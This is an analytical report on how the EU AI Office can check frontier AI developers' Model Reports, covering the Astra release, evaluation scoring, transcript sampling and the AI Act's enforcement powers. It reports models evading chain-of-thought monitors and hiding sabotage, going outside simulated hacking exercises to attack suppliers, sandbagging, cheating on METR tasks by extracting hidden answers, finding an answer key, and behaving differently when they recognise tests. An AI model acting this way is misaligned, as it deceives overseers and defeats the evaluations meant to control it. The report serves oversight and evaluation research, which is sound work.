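OpenAI released Astra despite publishing unfavorable information about one of its safeguards, so the decision is a good test of all this.

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that this monitoring worked less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, the models had to follow odd rules about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning might also be able to keep incriminating things out of it.

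There was some evidence that Astra could make itself harder to monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, and at the highest effort settings it wrote none during some successful attacks. In another test, which did ask Astra to hide sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, it had some success keeping the alert below the level that pages the security team.

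Other results were more reassuring. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on the decoy target. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that it behaves better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

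Like the typical justification, this one depends on a safeguard holding, and here the safeguard is the model's own good behaviour. The evidence for that behaviour comes largely from tests, which Astra often seems to have recognised as tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

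The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges. In 60 of 499 runs the model went outside the exercise and took malicious actions, such as attacking the suppliers of open-source software. The number fell to 2 in 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. AISI couldn't tell how far Astra was acting on a belief that the environment was simulated.

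The two layers also aren't independent. Written reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model is behaving well for the right reasons, so if it becomes less informative, the evidence for the other layer weakens too. OpenAI writes that if later models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour.

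The release looks defensible on the published evidence, mainly because monitors with access to the model's actions still worked in most of the tests. Releasing a model that could reliably evade those monitors too would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't state the limit. In a Model Report, the limit would belong among the conditions under which the justification fails. If OpenAI gave the AI Office a number, officials could hold the next model to it, rather than leaving OpenAI free to move the limit. Officials wouldn't need to know anything about monitoring to demand that number.

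The AI Office should also have learned about the problem early, because the Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what even an interim report should cover.

### Comparing a model with a safer one

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a provider can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk. The provider must still send a Model Report, and Measure 7.2 does not waive the justification for such models. But most of the justification can then be an argument that the reference model's risk was acceptable and the new model's risk is no greater.

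If the comparison works, the provider doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk, and doesn't have to give outside researchers access to the model for monitoring after release. Because it removes these checks, the comparison matters more to the AI Office than its length in the report suggests.

When the justification relies on a comparison with a reference model, parts of it are unusually easy to check. Officials can consult the reference model's Model Report, which the AI Office must have received unless the model is older than the Code. They can also check for serious incidents with the reference model, because signatories have to report those to the AI Office. In principle, they can compare the two models' scores on the lightweight benchmarks.

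It's harder to check whether the provider has left out a difference that matters. The rule covers only differences the provider knows of, and the official would need detailed descriptions of both models to find others. The provider may also disregard "minor" increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, which leaves room for judgement. If a provider compared each new model with the last one, a series of minor increases could add up to a major one. The Code seems to guard against this by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. However, it doesn't specify whether a model that skipped parts of that assessment under the exemption counts as having completed it. The AI Office should insist that such a model doesn't count.

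OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models show why benchmark scores aren't enough. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, as High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. If OpenAI wanted to use Astra as the reference model for GPT-6 Sol's cyber risk, GPT-6 Sol would probably pass the comparison of capabilities. But OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6, not the stronger ones it built for Astra. When tested without any safeguards outside the model, GPT-6 Sol also resisted only 79.8% of a set of cyber-related jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 91.5% for Astra. The Code counts safety mitigations among the differences that can rule out the exemption. An official would therefore have to decide whether a less capable model with weaker safeguards is as safe as a more capable one with stronger safeguards, which is much harder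 than comparing benchmark scores.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks aren't acceptable. A provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

### Who should make the judgements

Martino Lena argues that a model's safety depends on dozens of decisions that look technical but are value judgements, and that a general duty to disclose acceptance criteria doesn't cover any of them. Three examples are counting refusals as successes, the Astra release, and the choice of which outsiders get to test a model. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been in good faith, but thinks regulators shouldn't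 have to depend on that.

Under the Code, the AI Office would learn only part of this. The Model Report must explain why the provider chose its external evaluators, but it need not explain why the provider left out a particular one while using others.

Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy of such judgements, which could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would have to give the principles behind each decision but could still decide as they liked. The AI Office could produce a first version of the taxonomy without waiting for the companies, since the examples of such judgements come from public documents.

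The proposal is modest, and some of it doesn't need a revision of the Code. Measure 10.1 already requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions and be able to justify their choice of methods. The AI Office could list the decisions it cares about, starting with how providers treat refusals, and ask every signatory for the same items. Companies might learn to answer with stock phrases, but even those would show that a company had made a choice, and officials could compare them with what the company did.

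Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety standards, because the technology moves too quickly. The experts who wrote the Code similarly recognised that providers should be free to use alternatives that work at least as well. OpenAI's experience with its own tests supports this view. It has retired two of its three earlier biology tests for the Critical level and two cyber tests that had become too easy. Astra scored 100% on one of the replacement cyber tests even at its lowest reasoning effort, although OpenAI suspects that it had seen some of the vulnerabilities in training. If the AI Office had based a tier on those tests in 2025, the tier might be useless by now.

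That is a good argument against fixing the tests, but a weaker one against fixing the level of danger. OpenAI changed its tests for the Critical level in biology, but the level still means help with developing a highly dangerous new threat. The AI Office could try to agree on similar descriptions as a common minimum, through guidance or a revised Code, and let each provider work out how to measure them. Providers would have less room to choose a convenient threshold, and officials could compare each provider's threshold with the common minimum.

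But a common tier wouldn't have settled the Astra case. OpenAI concluded that its model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and released it because its leadership, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group, judged the safeguards sufficient. The AI Office would also need to decide how good safeguards must be above the tier, which is at least as hard to specify as the tier itself.

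## Evaluation results and the raw data behind them

Wherever a provider sets its tiers, its claim that a model falls below one usually depends on test scores. The AI Office mostly doesn't have the records behind those scores: the tasks, the transcripts (the full record of what the model received, wrote and did in each run), the scoring code and the settings. To produce a score, the provider makes many choices about what to run, when to stop and what to count as a success, and different choices can put the same model above or below a tier.

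### What the provider has to send

The provider must report all relevant results and describe each test. Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires it to compare scores across versions of the model and across test settings. If a version without safeguards solves 22 tasks and the released version solves 12, the official can see that the safeguards account for most of the low score.

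"All results" should cover more than the final tests before release. Providers must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and must describe those trigger points in their Framework. These evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standard of rigour, but their results may still be relevant to a systemic risk. An official could list the trigger points and ask what the provider found at each one, which is one of the few ways to look for missing results using documents alone.

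The provider must attach at least five random samples from each evaluation, along with any transcript that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office asks, the provider must send "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples. The Code doesn't specify what the number must be sufficient for, or whether a sample includes the reasoning the model wrote before answering, which is often the most informative part.

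The provider must describe the access and resources it gave its testers, and Appendix 3.4 gives some criteria for judging them. Testers should have the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough time (at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods). An official can check the report against these criteria in a few minutes.

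The Code does not require the provider to send the full set of transcripts, the test code or the model. The glossary suggests a secure release of data and code, which could also cover the computing environment and elicitation techniques, but this is optional, so the AI Office may not receive any of it.

Providers might not keep all the transcripts. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but it doesn't mention transcripts. A provider that deleted them after a year could argue that it had complied, though it could no longer answer a request for more samples. The AI Office should therefore request transcripts early, whether under the Code or with its legal powers to demand information.

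### How much 12 out of 40 shows

The invented provider's model solved 12 of 40 cyber-attack tasks, and the tier begins at 50%. Even if the provider made no mistakes, 40 tasks is a small test, and the model might have done better or worse on another 40 of the same kind. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

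(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.30), n is the number of tasks (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

The whole range is below 50%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain why the model fell short of the tier. If the model had solved two more tasks, though, the top of the range would have been just above 50%. An official can do this calculation from the report alone, even if the provider hasn't. The Code mentions statistical significance only as one possible way to show that a test is sound.

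The interval accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the 40 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter and that the provider scored every run correctly.

### Refusals

Suppose that 10 of the 28 failures were refusals. The model declined to attempt the attack, and the scoring program recorded a failure. The provider could count those runs in three ways:

| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Score | 95% interval |
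|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18% to 45% |
| Leave them out | 12 of 30 (40%) | 25% to 58% |
| Count them as successes | 22 of 40 (55%) | 40% to 69% |

The same runs put the model below the tier if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. Eight refusals would have been enough to change the conclusion.

Counting refusals as failures confuses what the model can do with what it will do. That may be fine for measuring safeguards, but the tier is about capability, and an attacker might get around the refusals. Counting them as successes errs in the other direction, because the model would probably have failed some of those tasks if it had tried. Appendix 3.4 leans towards correcting for refusals. It lists them alongside software bugs as something that might artificially lower capability estimates, and it requires providers to give testers the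 engineering support to fix them. The best solution is to rerun the test on a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse, so that the provider doesn't have to choose between the three scores.

OpenAI uses both approaches for GPT-6 Astra. It counts refusals as successes in the biology tests for its High level, and reports results from a helpful-only version in the tests for Critical. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the treatment of refusals decides whether Astra passes the threshold. That test has only 60 questions, and the gap between Astra's two scores comes from 16 answers that OpenAI classed as refusals or partial refusals.

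SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excludes refusals from its scores. If OpenAI had done the same on the tacit knowledge test, Astra would have scored about 38 out of 44, or 86%. That is also above the 80% threshold, so Astra falls below it only under the least cautious scoring method.

How refusals are treated makes no practical difference on the virology troubleshooting test, because Astra is far above the threshold either way. An official who is short of time could therefore ask for refusal counts only where a different treatment might move the model across a tier. The counts would also need some checking, because OpenAI uses automated probes to decide which answers are refusals, and readers can't tell from a system card how often the probes are wrong.

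It would be enough for an official to require every provider to report the number of refusals and the score under each way of treating them, without deciding which treatment is right. This would take almost no extra work because the provider already has the data.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating raises the same problem as refusals, and the differences can be much larger. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it with a suite of software tasks.

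GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

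| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Eleven hours is about a day and a half of work, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

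METR still concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement and that its software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it means the conclusion depended little on the test METR had set out to run.

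A Model Report that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would be accurate and follow METR's usual method, but the reader would not know that another method gives a figure more than 20 times as high. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it scored the test, so the report should include the rule on cheating. The measure doesn't explicitly require the results under other rules or the number of runs affected.

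The right way to count cheating attempts also depends on the risk. A model that breaks into the test environment to steal the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the programming, but the break-in is evidence that it could help with cyber-attacks. The AI Office might therefore want the same attempts counted as failures for one risk and as warning signs for another, which is only possible if the provider reports them separately.

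### What five transcripts can reveal

The random samples are the only raw data the AI Office receives by default, and they are more likely to miss a problem that affects fewer runs. In the example, five transcripts drawn at random from the 40 have about a 78% chance of including at least one of the 10 refusals. If a broken tool had instead spoiled two of the runs, the chance of seeing at least one of those would be only 24%.

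| Problem | Chance that five random transcripts include a case | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 refusals in 40 runs | 78% | 10 |
| 2 spoiled runs in 40 | 24% | 31 |
| A fault in 1% of a very large set | 5% | 299 |
| 34 serious flags in 54,218 runs | 0.3% | About 4,600 |

If a fault appears in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in n transcripts is 0.99 to the power of n, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The AI Office can use these calculations to define "a sufficiently large number" by deciding how rare a fault it wants to catch and asking for enough samples to make missing it unlikely. For a test with 40 runs, it could ask for all of them.

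The last row uses real figures from OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times. Random samples are unlikely to include events that rare. The official would have to rely on the provider's duty to send particular transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the provider decides which ones qualify.

The official also couldn't work out the total number of refusals from one refusal in a sample of five, since the whole set could contain anywhere from a couple to about 25. The official would know to ask for more, but couldn't yet say whether the model was above the tier.

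The bigger weakness is that the provider draws the sample. If 10 of the 40 runs are refusals, a random sample of five has a 22% chance of containing none. A dishonest provider that kept redrawing would need about five tries on average to get a sample without refusals, and officials could not tell it from an honest one. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this, but the AI Office could easily rule it out by having the provider send a numbered list of every run it started, with the scores, and letting officials choose the numbers.

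With such a list, officials who suspect that a score is too low could also sample only the failures. A random sample of five of the 28 failures would have a 91% chance of including at least one of the 10 refusals. The Code requires random samples but doesn't specify who draws them or prevent officials from asking for a random sample of the failures.

### Faults that transcripts can settle

A reader with enough knowledge of the subject can tell from the transcripts whether the model refused, whether the scoring program marked a run correctly and whether the task worked. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains several examples.

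In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that only one was correct, but found from the transcripts that some versions in training had worked this out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true". This was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring the test.

In a cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra a known software flaw and asked it to develop a working attack. Astra failed, but then recalled a different flaw from memory and successfully attacked that instead. Because of cases like this, OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on the test was inflated. In another test, OpenAI found that the public scoring program couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had another AI agent examine each transcript.

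None of these problems would have been visible in the scores. Reading transcripts also takes skill, since an official who didn't know the field might not notice that the model had attacked the wrong flaw.

Some errors come from an evaluation's settings, and the transcript may still look normal. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September 2026. It revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days later because it had misconfigured the evaluation. An official would have needed the configuration files or a rerun to find that error.

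### Faults that transcripts can't settle

A transcript shows what the model did under the test conditions, but not what it would have done with more time, better tools or more attempts.

OpenAI's test of Astra against a web browser shows how much a test's length can affect its result. Astra worked without expert guidance, with web access and up to 64 subordinate AI agents. Its first successful attack took 29 hours, against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If OpenAI had stopped after 24 hours, the transcript would have shown a failure, with no proof that Astra would succeed five hours later.

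The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve. A test that allows one attempt per task will therefore make the model look much weaker than a test that allows twelve, and a real attacker can usually try again.

OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations are "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompting, additional training or longer runs might bring out more. Such results can prove that a model has reached the tier, but not that it hasn't. The provider has to cover the remaining uncertainty with its safety margin, so disagreements about elicitation are about how large that margin needs to be. Transcripts can contain signs that the model could have done better, such as runs that hit a time limit while it was making progress.

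Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect. A model that can't solve a task and one that pretends it can't may produce the same failed attempt. OpenAI writes that it would be difficult to tell the two apart conclusively from the model's actions alone. The model's written reasoning may help, but Astra's sandbagging results showed that a monitor reading it can miss most cases when the model is trying to hide them.

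Transcripts also don't show which tests the provider never ran, so the report is more useful than the raw data for finding gaps in testing. Providers must develop scenarios for how each systemic risk might come about, and an official can check whether at least one test corresponds to each scenario. If a provider's scenarios include an attack on a power grid but none of its tests involve industrial control systems, the official can ask why.

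### Models that notice they are being tested

Even a well-run test may be misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in their work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes their main result, which was that the model took covert actions more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

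The newer evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several studies. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. These differences make it risky to apply the result from OpenAI's models to every provider. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

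If the provider includes the model's reasoning in its transcripts, an official could count how often the model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this for its simulation of coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a useful check that any provider could include in a Model Report, but it doesn't rule out that Astra recognised the test without writing it down.

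Anthropic has some evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. It interpreted a model's internal representations and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that unspoken recognition is substantially more common than spoken recognition. Their figure for spoken recognition, about 9%, comes from a different evaluation, so the gap is uncertain. A checker can't measure unspoken recognition from transcripts alone and needs access to the model's internals.

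Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. They prove that it can't be determined from an averaged score. For example, one model might misbehave in every test-like situation and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. On an equal mix of the two situations, both models would misbehave 50% of the time, but the differential would be 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

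Their worked example is closer to what a Model Report might contain. A provider finds that its model schemes in 5% of test runs and claims that the true rate is below 10%. If being in a test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25% and the claim is false. The 20 points are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real figure for any current model. But the example shows that the most fragile claims are those about how rarely a model does something. They may be false outside the test, and a provider needs them when it relies on a model's good behaviour. A claim that the model can do something remains true of the conditions in which the model did it.

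A model can also score higher because it recognises a test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. In that case, a transcript was enough to reveal the problem.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose running the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings and comparing the results. This would suit coding or office work, but no realistic test of a large-scale attack on infrastructure would be acceptable. The Code's glossary suggests that providers document how a test environment differs from the real world. An official can check that a provider has done so, but it may be impossible to measure how much the difference affects results for the most dangerous capabilities.

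### What developers publish about elicitation

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Examples include giving the model more computing time, adding tools and supporting software, training it further and improving the prompts. Providers must also match the abilities of likely attackers and test the model in the way they expect people to use it, including with the tools it will have.

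The Future of Life Institute compared this standard with what eight developers had published about their models from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their elicitation. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in cyber tests. OpenAI listed several techniques for GPT-5 but didn't always specify which evaluations it had used them in. The institute marked elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

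The institute found no public information about elicitation by the five companies, though they may still have done some. The Code could add much of this missing information. xAI has signed the safety chapter, so its Model Reports have to describe the elicitation for each evaluation, which its public documents on Grok-4 didn't mention. The same duty should put an end to general statements. The system card for Astra introduces its capability tests by saying that OpenAI used methods "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", though it gives more detail for some tests. If a Model Report used the same wording, an official could reject "where relevant" and ask for the details of each test.

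It is harder to check that a provider has matched the abilities of attackers, because someone first has to decide who the attackers are. The Code's glossary does this for model theft, describing non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the invented provider is worried about a group like that, an official could ask why it gave its model only ten minutes per task. The official would need descriptions of the attacker and the test, but no raw data.

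Stelling and colleagues give a more favourable picture of industry practice. They reviewed public documents from more than a dozen companies and, for most of the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft, found relevant passages from at least five of them. But a relevant passage may not meet the standard, and they stress that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. Writing about elicitation shows that a company knows the topic matters, but whether its methods are state-of-the-art depends on how they compare with its competitors' methods, and only the AI Office can make that comparison from the confidential reports.

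## What the AI Office can legally demand

An official who doubts that the invented provider's model solved 12 of 40 tasks can begin by asking the company. If that doesn't settle the matter, the AI Office has other ways to check the report, up to testing the model itself. The AI Act gives some of these powers to the Commission and others to the AI Office by name, but the AI Office does the work under all of them.

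### Voluntary answers

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these talks since the providers' duties began in August 2025. It expects to continue and perhaps intensify them, and to use its formal powers where they aren't enough. It can start a dialogue without a legal trigger but can't fine a provider for declining one.

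Talking to a provider's staff is a good way for officials to examine an inference. They could ask why the provider thinks 20 percentage points is a large enough margin, and might learn more from a short conversation with the right engineer than from several letters. They can also find out which records exist before demanding them. But conversations are unreliable for establishing figures, because officials hear only what the staff remember or choose to mention.

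Signatories have also promised to provide extra random samples from the evaluations on request, along with the detailed descriptions listed in Measure 10.1 of the Code. These cover the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and how the model fits into larger AI systems. Signatories need not compile the record of their key decisions until the AI Office asks for it. An account compiled a year later may make a decision look more orderly than it was, so officials should also ask for the minutes and messages from the time.

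Neither measure sets a deadline for answering. The Commission also cannot fine a company merely for breaking a promise in the Code, because fines are for breaches of the Act. But Article 89, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, lets the AI Office monitor whether providers adhere to approved codes. A signatory that ignored the Office's questions could expect a binding request.

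The Code doesn't require companies that haven't signed it to give the AI Office any of this, but part of Measure 10.1 overlaps with the law. According to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the Measure covers the documentation that Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI requires from every provider of a model with systemic risk. Meta would therefore need that documentation for any such model, although it hasn't committed to attaching five random samples to a report.

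### Binding requests for information

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may demand the documentation a provider has drawn up to meet its duties, or any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

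The Commission may also request information from a provider on behalf of the Scientific Panel, if the Panel substantiates its need for the information and the request is necessary and proportionate for the Panel's tasks.

The Article doesn't set how long a provider has to answer. The European Commission adopted more detailed rules on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August, eight days after enforcement began. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

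"Any additional information" is broad enough to include transcripts, scoring code and the complete list of runs, provided the AI Office can explain why it needs them. The wording of the request matters, because the invented provider can answer "describe your cyber evaluations" with another description. If officials instead ask for every run it started on the 40 tasks, with the date, model version and score, they'll get a list that is either complete or incomplete.

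A request can't recover transcripts that the provider has deleted. The Commission probably also can't use Article 91 to make a provider run a new experiment, since the Article requires the provider to supply information and doesn't mention producing new evidence. The provider might agree to run one anyway, especially if the AI Office would otherwise run it.

### Testing the model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations:

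- to assess whether the provider complies, where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's approval.

The compliance route seems to require a formal request for information first. If the AI Office had only asked questions in a dialogue, a provider could object that it hadn't yet gathered any information under Article 91. The requests the AI Office has sent since August 2026 may therefore also be a step toward evaluations. The Act doesn't define "insufficient". A provider might argue that complete and plausible documents are sufficient, while the AI Office could answer that documents can't show whether a rerun would give the same result.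 The AI Office has the better argument when the decision to release depends on that result.

The AI Office can use the systemic-risk route without earlier requests or any sign of a breach. The words "in particular" also mean that it doesn't have to wait for an alert, so this is probably the faster route when a model has just done something unexpected.

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs, the connections through which software uses a model) or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The implementing regulation goes into more detail. Depending on the aim of the evaluation, access may include:

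- the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and the time limit in a formal decision. It may also set minimum speeds, which would matter if officials wanted to rerun each of the 40 tasks a dozen times. The provider must remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The regulation doesn't specify who pays for the computing power.

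The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do. With those logs, the provider would learn the AI Office's test tasks and might train later models on them, deliberately or not, which would make the tasks unreliable for the next evaluation.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure, and it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. In assessing their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against a candidate but doesn't automatically disqualify them. Allowing some of these candidates may be unavoidable, because people who know how to test these models have often done it for the companies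 that make them. Experts must also protect the information they see. A provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto under the regulation.

### Requiring changes

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can ask for changes under *Article 93*. The Article covers three kinds of measures:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty of companies outside the EU to appoint a representative;
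- safeguards against a systemic risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties that apply only to models with systemic risk, so the Commission can't clearly use that item to make a provider redo a poor risk assessment. The Commission could instead evaluate the model and require safeguards, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55. A recital of the Act (as reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online edition) supports a broader reading, because it describes requests for appropriate measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" generally. But a recital only helps to interpret an article, and a provider could reasonably insist on the article's wording.

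The Article sets no condition for withdrawal beyond the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. As written, it therefore lets the Commission demand withdrawal, the harshest measure, without an evaluation, even though the Commission needs one to demand a better filter. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary without strong evidence.

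The item on safeguards doesn't require a breach. Suppose the invented provider follows its own 50% tier correctly, but an evaluation shows that its model can take control of a power grid. The Commission could require safeguards without proving that the tier was inappropriate under the Code. This is the closest the Act comes to letting the AI Office apply its own judgement of acceptable risk, although the concern must be serious and the evidence must come from an evaluation.

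The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compared this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies. Binding commitments would also help with checking, because they could require the provider to report specific figures at fixed intervals.

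Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. In such a case, the AI Office could act on a Model Report with an obvious gap before checking the rest. However, Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and Article 101 asks the Commission only to lay down detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A company blocked from launching a product might well argue in court that the regulation exceeds the Commission's powers under the Act.

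### Fines

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the Article lists four grounds:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
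- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Christoph gave a lower ceiling on fines, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to comply with information requests or deny access. Article 101 contains no such ceiling. That figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, covers misleading information given to national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

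The difference matters for trust in the reports. If the ceiling were 3% for a dangerous omission but 1% for hiding it, a company that had already broken the rules might do better to conceal the evidence. With a single ceiling, the maximum fine is the same for both. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, so a 1% ceiling would be about €6 billion lower.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

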